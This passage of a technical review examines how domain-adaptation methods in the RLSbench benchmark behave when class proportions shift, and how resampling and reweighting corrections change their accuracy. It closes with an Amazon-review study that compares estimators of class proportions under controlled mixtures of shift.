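RLSbench leaves the source proportions alone and draws new ones for the target from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random lists of shares that add up to 1. If p_t0(y) is the original share of class y in the target, the new shares follow

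p_t(y) ~ Dir(α·p_t0(y)), with α = 0.5, 1, 3 or 10.

A smaller α makes the class proportions more uneven. The fifth severity level adds no shift and keeps the original proportions, which can already differ between source and target, as they do in DomainNet.

One way to see how severe a given α is, is to ask how likely two randomly chosen target examples are to share a class. If S is that chance under the original proportions, the formula gives an expected chance of

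(1 + α·S) / (1 + α)

under the new ones. For k equally common classes, S is 1/k.

| | 2 classes | 10 classes | 65 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| α = 10 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| α = 3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

At α = 0.5, one class usually dominates the target. With ten classes that are equally common in the source data, always predicting the target's largest class would be right at least 70% of the time on average. With two classes, one makes up more than 95% of the target in about half of all draws. Few hospitals or shops would see a change of this size, though an epidemic or a screening programme might come close.

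The same α produces a much larger shift in datasets with many classes. At α = 10, the chance that two randomly drawn examples share a class rises by a tenth with two classes but almost sevenfold with 65. A "mild" shift is therefore a small change for a tumour classifier but a large one for Office-Home.

Values of α are not comparable between papers either, because some researchers give every class the parameter α itself, without multiplying it by the class's original share. For ten equal classes and α = 0.5, this gives a chance of 0.25 instead of 0.70.

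### What random proportions do to the scores

RLSbench measures ordinary accuracy, the share of all target examples that a model classifies correctly. The first benchmark used the mean of the per-class accuracies instead, which ignores how common the classes are. Ordinary accuracy suits a practitioner who cares about the total number of errors. With this measure, a score at α = 0.5 depends largely on how well the model recognises whichever class the random draw made dominant.

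These ups and downs cancel out for the source-only classifier. It is trained without target data, so its accuracy on each class is fixed, and its overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies weighted by p_t(y). The Dirichlet draws average to p_t0(y), so the classifier's expected accuracy is the same at every α. This need not hold for an adapted model, because the drawn proportions influence its training. If its average accuracy falls as α shrinks, the adaptation is responsible. With only two draws per setting, however, the average for any one dataset can be far from its expected value.

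Small test sets add more noise. To change the proportions without repeating images, one has to leave some out. If class y has n_y test images, the new test set can hold at most

N = min over y of n_y / p_t(y)

images. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so N cannot fall below 1,000. Office-Home has about 15,500 images spread over four domains and 65 classes, or roughly 60 per class in each domain. The default split in the code from Garg and colleagues uses 80% of the data for training, which leaves about 12 test images per class. If one class then has to supply 80% of the target, the test set shrinks to 15 images, and a single image moves the score by almost 7 percentage points.

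Some published Office-Home scores, such as 83.3% and 87.5%, would fit test sets of about this size, since they match 20 and 21 correct answers out of 24. This is not proof, because any long list of scores will contain a few simple fractions by chance, but it is a reason to put little weight on differences of a few points on Office-Home under severe shift.

The unlabelled images for adaptation may shrink in number in the same way. With 48 training images per class, sampling without replacement so that one class makes up 80% leaves only 60 images. A method that fails at α = 0.5 could then be failing partly because it has so few images to learn from. This explanation is weaker for large datasets. When ten classes start out equally common, raising one to 80% still leaves an eighth of the images, which is thousands in CIFAR-10.

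### Methods that align features

Garg and colleagues tested 13 popular methods. Four of them (DANN, CDANN, IW-DANN and IW-CDANN) train a second network, the domain classifier, to tell source features from target features.

In DANN, the domain classifier minimises its own error, L_domain, while the feature extractor and the main classifier minimise

L_class − λ·L_domain,

where L_class is the error on labelled source examples and λ sets the strength of the alignment. The minus sign rewards features that confuse the domain classifier. In the released code, a special layer between the two networks does the work. It passes the features on unchanged, but when the training signal travels back through it, the layer reverses the sign. One step of training thus improves the domain classifier and makes its task harder.

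DANN compares the features of all classes together, so it tends to mix up classes when the proportions differ. CDANN is designed to compare them class by class. It multiplies each of 256 features by each of the model's class probabilities and gives the domain classifier all the products. If the model gives "chair" a probability of 1, only the products for "chair" can differ from zero, and the domain classifier can compare that image with other chairs. If every prediction were correct, the features could match within each class, and different class proportions would do no harm. But target images have no labels, so CDANN has to use the model's predictions, and a target table misclassified as a chair is matched with the source chairs.

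IW-DANN and IW-CDANN come from *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, the paper that called ordinary alignment flawed. These importance-weighting (IW) methods estimate the ratios p_t(y)/p_s(y) during training with a confusion-matrix estimator and weight the source examples by them. If pneumonia is five times rarer in the target, each source image with pneumonia counts for a fifth as much. The weighted source then has the same class proportions as the target, so aligning the two no longer forces healthy patients into the wrong group.

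The estimate and the alignment depend on each other. The confusion matrix gives the right ratios only if the features of each class already match across domains, which is the goal of the alignment. A new scanner distorts the first estimates, so the method aligns the target with a wrongly weighted source. Training may then correct the error or reinforce it.

### Self-training methods

Pseudo-labelling, the simplest self-training method in RLSbench, uses only the pseudo-labels whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The released code gradually raises the weight of these labels, so the early ones, which are the least reliable, have little effect on training.

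FixMatch adds a demand for consistency. For each target image it makes two copies:

1. It alters the first copy only slightly, for example by flipping it, and records the model's prediction.
2. If the confidence is above the threshold, the prediction becomes the pseudo-label.
3. It alters the second copy strongly and trains the model to give it the same label.

The strong alterations change colour, contrast or sharpness, rotate the image by up to 30 degrees, and cover a square up to half the image's width. A model that learns to ignore such changes may also classify images from a new camera or scanner more accurately.

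A change in class proportions makes these pseudo-labels less reliable even when each class looks the same as before. For example, when pneumonia prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the share of patients flagged by the earlier classifier who have the disease falls from 80% to 31%. Self-training still labels every flagged patient as a pneumonia case, so more than two thirds of its pneumonia labels are wrong.

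A confidence threshold does not remove the problem, because the model's confidence reflects the source proportions. If a model calibrated at 50% prevalence gives pneumonia a probability of 95%, the true probability at 10% prevalence is 68%. About a third of the pneumonia labels that only just pass a 95% threshold are therefore wrong.

NoisyStudent works in rounds. A trained "teacher" model first labels the target images after only slight cropping and flipping. A "student" model then learns from the labelled source images and the teacher's labels on target images. Strong image alterations and dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the student's features, make the task harder. The released code gives the teacher's labels the same weight as the true source labels. The teacher does not change during the round, so the student's mistakes cannot alter the labels it is learning from, whereas in FixMatch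 the model's mistakes can alter them after every step.

SENTRY, which did well on the Office-Home tasks of the first benchmark, combines its consistency check with class-balanced training batches, using true labels to balance the source data and pseudo-labels to balance the target data. It is the only self-training method here designed for changing class proportions.

The code also contains a version of COAL, but it selects pseudo-labels by a single confidence threshold instead of keeping the same fraction of every predicted class, as the original method does. Its scores would therefore not be a fair test of the original.

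### Methods that adjust a finished model

BN-adapt, TENT and CORAL belong to the test-time family.

BN-adapt relies on batch normalisation, a common layer that subtracts an average from each internal signal and divides by its standard deviation. After training, a network normally keeps using the averages from the source data. BN-adapt updates those averages by running the target images through the network. If a new scanner makes every image brighter, subtracting the new average removes the extra brightness.

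The average of a signal also depends on which classes are common. Suppose a signal is centred on +1 for patients with pneumonia and on −1 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the two groups are equally common in the source, the average is 0, and a classifier that separates them at 0 gets 84% right. If only 10% of target patients have pneumonia, the average drops to −0.8. Subtracting this average moves the centre for patients without pneumonia from −1 to −0.2, and the classifier then gets 42% of them wrong. The table compares five such cases. In the last three, a brighter scanner adds 1 to every signal.

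| Scanner | Patients with pneumonia | Source-only accuracy | Accuracy after BN-adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| Same | 10% | 84% | 62% |
| Brighter | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Brighter | 10% | 55% | 62% |
| Brighter | 90% | 93% | 62% |

With the brighter scanner and unchanged proportions, BN-adapt gains 10 points. When the proportions change as well, it gains 7 points if most patients are healthy but loses 31 if most are ill, because the unadapted classifier tends to predict "pneumonia", which is then usually correct. Averaged over these two cases, the source-only classifier gets 74% right, the same as with equal proportions, while BN-adapt drops to 62%. A real network has many such signals and layers, but the example shows how a method that helps with a new scanner can do harm when the proportions change too.

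TENT freezes everything in the network except the scale and offset of each normalised signal. It adjusts these to make the predictions on target images more certain, by minimising their entropy,

−Σ_y f_y(x)·log f_y(x).

The entropy of a prediction is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, even if that class is wrong. A model that assigned every image to the same class with full confidence would therefore reach the minimum. TENT relies on small updates and a reasonable starting point to avoid this.

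The released version of CORAL transforms the source features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, trains a new final layer on them, and then transforms the target features in the same way using the target's own correlations. Those correlations also change with the class proportions, so CORAL, like BN-adapt, can fail to separate the two kinds of shift.

BN-adapt and TENT both work by adjusting normalisation layers. The census network in the released code has none, so neither method can change it. The hospital-readmission network has only layer normalisation, which standardises each example separately and stores no averages from the source. BN-adapt therefore has nothing to update, but TENT can still adjust the layers' scales and offsets.

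### Results without correction

Most adaptation methods beat the source-only classifier when the target kept its original class proportions or differed from them only slightly. Their advantage shrank as α fell. At α = 0.5, nearly all did worse than the source-only classifier, with NoisyStudent the main exception. Garg and colleagues conclude that changes in class proportions cause more widespread failures than researchers had known.

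The mechanisms predict this pattern, because the benefit of adaptation comes from the change in appearance, which stays the same across severities, while the damage grows with the mismatch in proportions. An easier or harder baseline cannot explain the decline, since the source-only classifier has the same expected accuracy at every α. NoisyStudent's result may be partly due to its fixed teacher, which prevents errors from building up within a round, but the benchmark does not test that feature separately.

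RLSbench uses a demanding baseline, because its main source-only classifier trains with random image alterations. The test-time methods start from the same model. FixMatch's measured gain therefore excludes any benefit the alterations would give an unadapted classifier. The strength of the baseline matters, since more methods failed in the first benchmark when a later team trained a better one.

The two benchmarks trained and scored DANN differently, which may explain why it lost at α = 0.5 in RLSbench but beat the source-only classifier in all three suites of Tan and colleagues' benchmark. Tan and colleagues trained every method on class-balanced source batches, tuned the alignment to be weak, and gave each class equal weight in the score. RLSbench trains uncorrected DANN on the unadjusted source proportions, and the score depends mostly on the common classes.

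IW-DANN, IW-CDANN and SENTRY were designed for this setting, but often failed to improve on the source-only classifier. The likely weakness of the two weighted methods is that their estimates of the class proportions rely on each class's features already matching between the source and target data.

SENTRY's result is harder to interpret. Its training was unstable, and the team reran it with a batch size of 16. SENTRY makes several copies of every image, so to save memory, the code from Garg and colleagues splits each batch into six parts, processes them in turn and adds up the updates. Batch-normalisation layers then compute their averages from one part at a time, which makes the averages noisier because each part has fewer images. Balancing by pseudo-label is also cruder in a small batch, which cannot contain every class when there are 65 of them. SENTRY's poor results may therefore reflect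 its training set-up as well as its design. Practitioners can expect to spend time tuning it, and without target labels it is hard to know when the tuning has worked.

### When to stop training

Adaptation methods produce a different model after every pass through the data, and a practitioner has to choose one without target labels. Accuracy on held-out source data, the obvious criterion, is a poor guide to accuracy on the target. A self-trained model can keep learning wrong pseudo-labels for target images while its source accuracy stays high, because it still trains on the true source labels.

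Garg and colleagues compared stopping on source accuracy with picking the model that does best on labelled target data. Target accuracy was lower under the first rule, by about 2 percentage points on images and about 8 on tabular data. The second rule uses labels that nobody would have in practice, so it serves only as an upper limit for comparison.

These differences are as large as many that researchers report between methods. In the first benchmark's Office-Home tasks, for example, the method of Sun and colleagues led SENTRY by 1.9 points. Two teams could get a gap of that size from the same method if one used source accuracy to decide when to stop and the other used target accuracy. On tabular data, the choice of stopping rule matters about as much as the corrections for class proportions, which often add 2 to 10 points under large shifts.

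## RLSbench: what estimated proportions, resampling and reweighting changed

After finding that changes in class proportions cancel the gains from most adaptation methods, Garg and colleagues retrained the same methods with two corrections from earlier work. Resampling changes the data a method trains on, and reweighting adjusts the trained classifier's output probabilities. The team believes it was the first to combine the two and test the combination widely. The intuition is that if resampling gives the source and target training data equal class proportions, adaptation only has to handle the change in appearance. Reweighting can then fit the adapted classifier to the real target proportions.

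### The procedure, line by line

The procedure accepts almost any adaptation method. It needs labelled source data and unlabelled target data, with part of each held out from training.

1. Draw source examples so that every class is equally common.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, use the current model to predict a class for every target example.
3. Draw target examples so that every predicted class is equally common.
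4. Train for one pass on the two balanced sets with the chosen adaptation method. Repeat from step 2 until training ends.
5. Estimate the target proportions q̂(y) with the finished model and the held-out data. RLLS is the default estimator, and the team also tried EM and the average predicted probability.
6. Multiply each predicted probability f_y(x) by q̂(y) and normalise.

Steps 1 to 4 are resampling (RS) and steps 5 and 6 are reweighting (RW). Step 5 needs held-out source data because a large network makes almost no mistakes on its training examples, so a confusion matrix computed from them would understate its error rates. The held-out target data keep their natural proportions because those are the proportions to be estimated. Reweighting without resampling also requires dividing by p_s(y) in step 6.

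Another option is to resample only the target until its predicted classes match the source proportions. Garg and colleagues mention this but chose equal classes for simplicity.

### How balanced the balanced target is

Step 3 balances the predicted classes, which can differ from the true ones. For example, the pneumonia classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. At a hospital where prevalence has fallen to 10%, only 31% of flagged patients are ill, as are 3% of the others. Resampling makes half of each batch flagged patients, so the true share of pneumonia in the batch is about 17% instead of the intended 50%, though a more accurate classifier would bring it closer.

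| Correct on each class | True pneumonia share before resampling | After resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 17% |
| 95% | 10% | 34% |
| 99% | 10% | 46% |

Resampling also changes what the healthy patients in the batch look like. False positives make up 20% of healthy target patients but 42% of the healthy patients in the resampled batch, because the procedure draws flagged images more often. An alignment method would then fit its features to an unrepresentative sample of healthy lungs.

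Resampling does little damage when the class proportions have not changed. For example, if prevalence is still 50% but a noisier scanner doubles the false positive rate to 40%, true cases make up 46% of the resampled batch. Reweighting is riskier here because RLLS would estimate prevalence at 67%.

### Why resample instead of weighting the loss

A more familiar way to correct an imbalance is to multiply the training loss of each rare example by a constant. Giving an image nine times the weight has the same effect on the average loss as drawing it nine times as often. But in large networks the two methods can produce different models, as Garg and colleagues note, citing earlier studies.

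Part of the difference between resampling and reweighting comes from training in small steps. Suppose an ordinary step on a rare example removes 30% of the distance between a parameter and the value that suits that example. Nine such steps leave 0.7⁹ of the distance, or about 4%. A single step with nine times the weight covers 270% of the distance, so the parameter overshoots and ends up 1.7 times as far away as it began. Smaller steps would avoid the overshoot but slow down learning on everything else.

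Loss weights also lose their effect once a network fits its training data almost perfectly, because multiplying a near-zero loss by nine still gives a near-zero loss. Resampling partly shares this problem, but it also changes parts of training that loss weights do not affect. For example, batch normalisation computes its averages from the images in the batch, regardless of their weights. BN-adapt has no loss, so of the two corrections, only resampling can affect it.

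### How good the estimates were

RLSbench scores an estimate of the class proportions by its ℓ1 error,

Σ_y |q̂(y) − p_t(y)|,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate and at most 2. Estimating a prevalence of 67% when the truth is 50% gives an error of 0.33, because the healthy share is wrong by the same amount. Garg and colleagues plot these errors without printing the values, so their findings concern which estimates were better and not by how much.

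On images and tabular data, estimates of class proportions were usually better from adapted classifiers than from a source-only classifier, but this was not true on text. The paper's main text states the image result without qualification, but the appendix notes an exception at α = 0.5, the most severe shift. The exception matters because good estimates are most useful when the proportions have changed most. A plausible explanation is that severe shift interferes with adaptation, and a badly adapted classifier gives the estimator misleading predictions.

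Garg and colleagues also present a theorem, in slides about the benchmark, on what happens to BBSE when appearance changes. The reasoning behind it extends the two-class error formula. If C_t is the confusion matrix that actually holds in the target, the observed predictions are r = C_t·q, but the estimator still inverts the source matrix C, so

q̂ − q = C⁻¹·(C_t − C)·q.

The slides bound the resulting error in the ratios w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y), with unlimited data, by

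‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ k·‖w‖·κ·TV.

Here k is the number of classes, and TV is the total variation distance between the classifier's source and target outputs within a class. The condition number κ is the ratio of the most to the least that the confusion matrix can stretch a vector. It is 1 for a perfect classifier with equally common classes and grows as the classifier confuses classes more.

For the low-prevalence hospital in the first section, where a scanner raised the false positive rate from 20% to 25%, the bound is 0.30 and the actual error in the ratios is 0.21. The bound quickly becomes too loose to use as the number of classes grows. If one of 65 equally common source classes grows to 80% of the target, with κ = 5 and TV = 0.05, the bound is about 845, but two sets of ratios can differ by at most 92.

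The theorem uses the distance between the classifier's outputs, not the distance between the images themselves. If the classifier makes the same mistakes at two hospitals, the estimate will still be good even when their X-rays look obviously different. Adaptation can improve an estimate by bringing the error rates closer together or by making the classifier more accurate, which lowers κ.

### When the plain average is the better estimate

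None of the three estimators was best in every case. Garg and colleagues report a trade-off between the average predicted probability and the two corrected estimators, RLLS and EM, that depends on how severely the proportions have shifted.

The earlier pneumonia classifier, trained at 50% prevalence, shows where such a trade-off comes from. It outputs only two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, so RLLS and EM give the same estimates and share one column.

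| True prevalence | Average, FPR rises to 25% | RLLS or EM, FPR rises to 25% | Average, FPR rises to 40% | RLLS or EM, FPR rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 44.9% | 35.8% | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| 10% | 38.3% | 17.5% | 46.4% | 40.0% |

The average stays close to the source proportions regardless of the true prevalence, which helps when prevalence has hardly changed but is a serious fault when it has fallen to 10%. With the slightly noisier scanner, the average is the better estimate only if the true prevalence is between about 45% and 58%. With the much noisier scanner, that range widens to 25% to 71%.

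Choosing well therefore requires some idea of how much prevalence and appearance have each changed, and the hospital knows neither. Outside knowledge can help. For example, a clinic in the middle of an epidemic has good reason to expect a large change in prevalence, while one that has just replaced its scanner and serves the same patients does not.

### Why the two steps need each other

The single-signal example used to explain BN-adapt also shows how the corrections interact. The table covers the two earlier cases in which prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. Here, BN-adapt only subtracts the target average, and resampling continues until the classifier stops changing.

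| | Same scanner | Brighter scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 84% | 55% |
| Source-only, reweighted | 93% | 50% |
| BN-adapt | 62% | 62% |
| BN-adapt, reweighted | 64% | 64% |
| BN-adapt, resampled | 66% | 66% |
| BN-adapt, resampled and reweighted | 73% | 73% |

Reweighting the source-only classifier works very well if the scanner is the same. With the brighter scanner, the classifier flags 55% of patients and RLLS estimates a prevalence of 57%. Reweighting with that estimate makes the classifier even more likely to diagnose pneumonia, when it should make it much less likely.

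Reweighting alone barely helps BN-adapt, because subtracting the target average hides much of the change in prevalence. The classifier then flags 48% of patients, close to the 50% it flagged in the source, and RLLS estimates prevalence at 46%. With resampling, the classifier flags fewer patients and the estimate drops to 39%, so reweighting can help more.

Resampling could improve accuracy much more if its pseudo-labels were better. With the same scanner, a single round of resampling based on the source-only predictions raises BN-adapt's accuracy to 79%. Later rounds take their pseudo-labels from a classifier that earlier rounds have already shifted, and accuracy falls back to 66%. A real network combines many signals and separates the classes better than the classifier in this example, so its pseudo-labels should deteriorate less.

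### Effects across methods and severities

In RLSbench, resampling made no significant difference when the target's class proportions stayed the same or changed only slightly (α = 10). When α was 3 or lower, it typically improved every method on images, tabular data and text. Garg and colleagues found reweighting less dependable. It helped DANN, CDANN, FixMatch and pseudo-labelling when the shift was severe and did little otherwise. It also helped BN-adapt, TENT and NoisyStudent under severe shift, but could slightly reduce their accuracy when the proportions had barely changed.

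Individual datasets depart from these aggregate patterns. The scores below are accuracies averaged over each dataset's targets and severity levels.

| Dataset | Model | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | Source-only | RW | 50.5% | 48.2% |
| Office-Home | Source-only | RW | 59.4% | 57.9% |
| VisDA | Source-only | RW | 53.4% | 52.1% |
| MIMIC Readmission | DANN | RW | 56.4% | 55.1% |
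| MIMIC Readmission | DANN | RS and RW | 56.4% | 59.2% |
| FMoW | DANN | RS and RW | 60.1% | 54.5% |
| FMoW | CDANN | RS and RW | 60.8% | 55.2% |

The source-only model probably loses more from reweighting on the targets where appearance changes. Reweighting should do no harm on each dataset's control target, which comes from the source domain. If it did no harm there, the average loss on the other targets was at least 3.1 points on DomainNet, 2.0 on Office-Home and 1.9 on VisDA.

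On the hospital-readmission records, reweighting alone lowered DANN's accuracy, but resampling and reweighting together raised it by 2.8 points. This fits the single-signal example, in which reweighting needed the help of resampling. The resulting accuracy, 59.2%, is still poor. Judging by how RLSbench draws its proportions, the more common of the two classes should make up at least 65% of the target on average across the five severity levels. Someone who knew only which outcome was more common could therefore expect to do better by predicting it for every patient. Chance may explain some of the gap, since there are only two random draws per level, but the gap suggests that the estimates often failed to identify the more common class, or that the model's probabilities were too unreliable for reweighting to be effective.

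The pattern reverses on the satellite images of FMoW, where resampling caused most of the loss and reweighting alone helped both alignment methods, DANN and CDANN. The two steps together lowered their scores by 5.6 points each. A source-only classifier with reweighting reached 70.3%, about 10 points above either method without correction and 15 above either with both steps. Someone classifying satellite images from a new region would have done best to skip adaptation and correct only the final probabilities.

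### Possible explanations

Garg and colleagues link the harm from reweighting to how much class appearance changes. They observe that reweighting did not hurt BN-adapt, TENT or NoisyStudent, even when the proportions shifted only mildly, on datasets where they consider the change in p(x|y) comparatively benign, such as the BREEDS subpopulations, the hospitals of Camelyon and the replication of CIFAR-10. The three datasets on which reweighting hurt the source-only model fit this account, since their images change in artistic style or from synthetic to real.

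On Camelyon, however, the source-only classifier scored 77.0% and BN-adapt 85.7%, so the change of hospital did hurt an unadapted model. The change may have been "benign" only in the sense that recentring the network's signals removes much of its effect. How well reweighting works would then depend on the change in the classifier's error rates that remains after adaptation. This is an inference from the theorem, and the benchmark does not test it directly.

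Weak classifiers, rather than the change in appearance, could explain why reweighting hurt the source-only model on three datasets. The model's accuracy was at most 59.4% on each of them, and when a classifier confuses classes, its confusion matrix often magnifies errors. RLSbench cannot separate the two explanations, because a large change in appearance also lowers accuracy. Separating them would require varying the classifier's quality while holding the target fixed, for example by training the same network on smaller and smaller parts of the source.

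The shortage of images per class probably contributed to reweighting's poor performance on Office-Home, but it cannot be the only cause. Reweighting also hurt performance on VisDA, which has only 12 classes and tens of thousands of images.

Resampling caused most of the losses on FMoW, so they need a different explanation. DANN was about 60% accurate there, so roughly two in five pseudo-labels were wrong, and balancing by such labels can give a lot of weight to classes that the model predicts mostly by mistake. Wrong pseudo-labels alone don't explain the losses, because DANN was even less accurate on the readmission records and still gained from the full procedure. The number of classes may also matter. FMoW has 62 and the readmission task has only two, so mistakes on FMoW can spread over many more wrong classes, and balancing gives each rare class as much weight as the most common one. Balancing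 the source data may also have done harm, by repeating the few images of rare classes and showing the network fewer images of common ones. Training with only the source or only the target balanced would show which matters more.

Garg and colleagues list how estimators behave outside pure label shift as a subject for future work. They advise taking the benchmark's results "with grain of salt" because the problem is underspecified.

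### The combinations that held up

The best pairing depended on the kind of data.

| Data | Strongest combination | Closest alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Images | FixMatch with RS and RW | FixMatch without correction |
| Tables | CDANN with RS and RW | Source-only with RW |
| Text | Pseudo-labelling with RW, and source-only with RW | CDANN with RS and RW |

On images, correction raised FixMatch's average accuracy from 73.4% to 74.1%. FixMatch ranked above every other combination even without correction, so most of its lead came from the method itself. CDANN and DANN with both steps come next in the ranking of average accuracies in Garg and colleagues' slides. Reweighted source-only models do much worse on images than on other data and rank in the lower half.

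Correction generally helped, but the same ranking has some exceptions. NoisyStudent did slightly better without the two steps than with them, and a source-only model trained on unaltered images did slightly better when the team did not adjust its probabilities. NoisyStudent was also the main method that held up under severe shift without correction, so it had less to gain.

BN-adapt is the most attractive option for someone with little computing power, provided the network has batch-normalisation layers. On Camelyon, the two-step correction raised its accuracy from 85.7% to 89.3%, more than 12 points above the source-only classifier. Garg and colleagues recommend corrected BN-adapt and TENT as simple and strong baselines. At α = 0.5, these corrected versions often beat all other adaptation methods on images, although their averages over all severities are lower than FixMatch's.

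On tabular data, the four alignment methods did worse than the plain source-only classifier when trained without resampling and reweighting. With both steps, CDANN ranked first and DANN third. The source-only model with reweighting, which requires no adaptation, ranked second. A practitioner with tabular data could reasonably try that model first and switch to CDANN if it does better on a small labelled sample from the target.

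Adaptation added almost nothing on text. With reweighting, the source-only classifier averaged 89.1% and pseudo-labelling averaged 89.3%. This difference of 0.2 points comes from a single dataset with two random draws per severity level, so it is too small to rank the two methods. The result is consistent with the estimation errors, since text was the only kind of data on which adapted classifiers did not improve the estimates of class proportions.

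Methods designed for changing proportions did worse than older methods combined with resampling and reweighting. On images, IW-DANN ranked just below DANN and IW-CDANN just above CDANN, so estimating the proportions during training and weighting the source data by them changed little. With resampling and reweighting, DANN and CDANN ranked above both IW-DANN and IW-CDANN. SENTRY ranked below the augmented source-only model, though its unstable training makes that comparison less reliable. The usual objection to weighting the loss may explain part of the gap between the weighted and resampled methods, but they also estimate the proportions at different times, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to weighting.

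### Small averages and large gains

In the RLSbench abstract, Garg and colleagues report that the improvement is "often" 2 to 10 points under large shifts in class proportions, which they call "extreme" on the project page. In both places, they put the effect at less than half a point when the proportions do not change. Including the milder shifts may therefore explain why FixMatch gains only 0.7 points on average. For example, a method that gains 5 points at the two most severe of five levels and nothing at the other three has an average gain of 2 points.

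For FixMatch, the correction added an average of 0.7 points across the five levels of shift, or 3.5 points in total. If it made no difference at the two mildest levels, it added an average of about 1.2 points at the other three. If the whole gain came at the most severe level, it added 3.5 points there. The benefit is therefore at best at the lower end of the claimed range, unless losses at some levels offset larger gains at others.

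The gain a practitioner can expect also depends on the baseline. The 2 to 10 points measure how much correction improves an adaptation method that severe shift has already made worse, so some of that gain only recovers lost performance. On tabular data, for instance, DANN and CDANN were behind the source-only model until correction put them ahead. A fairer baseline for a corrected method is a source-only classifier with reweighting. DANN and CDANN had no advantage over this baseline on FMoW, and it matched the best adapted model on text.

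Even with a good combination, one still has to choose when to stop training. Garg and colleagues show in their slides that FixMatch lost accuracy when this choice was based on source data instead of labelled target data, and that the loss grew with the severity of the shift. Some labelled target examples are therefore still needed after correcting the class proportions, and they are most useful under the severe shifts for which the two steps were designed.

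## Product reviews: estimators of class proportions under controlled mixtures of shift

In the RLSbench paper, Garg and colleagues plotted the errors of their class proportion estimates without giving the values, and in most of their datasets the amount of change in appearance can't be adjusted. González and colleagues could adjust it in a simpler task, estimating the share of positive reviews in a batch of Amazon reviews. They varied that share and the kind of product separately, and reported most of the errors to three decimal places.

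From a crawl of 233.1 million reviews, the team kept those that had at least 200 characters and that at least one user had marked as useful. They worked with the two largest categories, books (7.8 million reviews) and electronics (1.9 million). In most of the experiments, reviews with four or five stars are positive, those with one or two are negative, and those with three are excluded.

The classifier is logistic regression, which adds up learned weights for the words in a review and converts the total into a probability that the review is positive. It learns from 5,000 reviews. For every setting, the team drew 50 test samples of 500 reviews each, and repeated each experiment with ten different training sets. They scored the estimators by mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and true share of positive reviews. With two classes, this is half the ℓ1 error used in RLSbench.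 An estimate of 52% when the true share is 50% is an error of 2 points.

### Six estimators

Four of the six estimators are familiar: the unadjusted count (CC), the average predicted probability (PCC), the two-class confusion-matrix estimator (ACC) and EM. The other two are PACC and DyS.

PACC, or probabilistic adjusted classify and count, applies the ACC correction to probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. Let m be the average predicted probability in the target, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages for positive and negative source reviews. The estimate is

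q̂ = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

If positive source reviews average 0.8, negative ones 0.3 and the target 0.45, PACC estimates that 30% of the target is positive.

DyS uses the full distribution of the probabilities. It builds one ten-bin histogram from the probabilities of the positive source reviews and another from those of the negative ones. It then searches for the mixing proportions that bring the combined histogram closest to the target histogram. González and colleagues prove that a simpler method, which matches only the average probability, is identical to PACC.

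Like ACC and EM, the two additions assume that p(x|y) stays the same. The team tuned the classifier separately for each estimator, using held-out source reviews sampled at many prevalences, so small differences between estimators may partly reflect the tuning.

### Five experiments

| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Share of positive reviews | The reviews within each class |
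| Products only | Share of book reviews | Share of positive reviews |
| Both | Share of book reviews and share of positive reviews | Each product has the same share of positives as the other |
| Hidden subgroup | Number of positive book reviews | All other groups of reviews |
| Definition | Number of stars that makes a review positive | The reviews themselves |

The experiment that changes both is a clean example of relaxed label shift, although González and colleagues call it mixed covariate shift. Under covariate shift, a given review would have the same chance of being positive before and after the shift. But making positive reviews rarer among books and electronics alike lowers that chance for every ambiguous review.

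This design also lets the experimenter set the ε in the definition of relaxed label shift. Within each class, the reviews are a mixture of book reviews and electronics reviews. If the share of book reviews changes from a in the source to b in the target, the total variation distance between the source and target class-conditional distributions is |a − b| times the distance between the distributions of book reviews and electronics reviews in that class. Since total variation distance is at most 1, ε is at most |a − b|. It is probably close to that limit, because a long review usually makes clear which kind of product it is about.

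### One change at a time

When only the prevalence changed, the estimators performed as label shift theory predicts. With a gap of 50 points between training and test prevalence, the average error was about 17 points for CC, 16 for PCC, 9 for ACC, 4 for PACC, 3 for DyS and between 2 and 3 for EM. ACC did worse than the other corrected methods mainly because one class made up only 2% of some training sets. With so few examples of that class, the estimated error rates are unreliable, and in 46 of ACC's 100 worst cases the divisor TPR − FPR was below 0.05.

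The next table gives errors in percentage points for classifiers trained on 50% positive reviews. In the first three rows, the training and test data contain the same mix of products. In the other rows, the products change completely between training and test.

| Training and test products | Positive in test | CC | PCC | ACC | PACC | DyS | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 25% | 7.7 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
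| Same mix | 50% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Same mix | 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Electronics to books | 25% | 2.9 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| Electronics to books | 50% | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Electronics to books | 75% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| Books to electronics | 25% | 19.4 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| Books to electronics | 50% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
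| Books to electronics | 75% | 6.6 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 8.6 |

When the product mix stays the same, EM errs by 1.5 points at every prevalence, while PCC errs by 10.2 points when only a quarter of the test reviews are positive. When prevalence stays at 50% but the products change from electronics to books, EM errs by 20.0 points and PCC by 6.5. PCC had the lowest error at every degree of change in the product mix when prevalence stayed the same.

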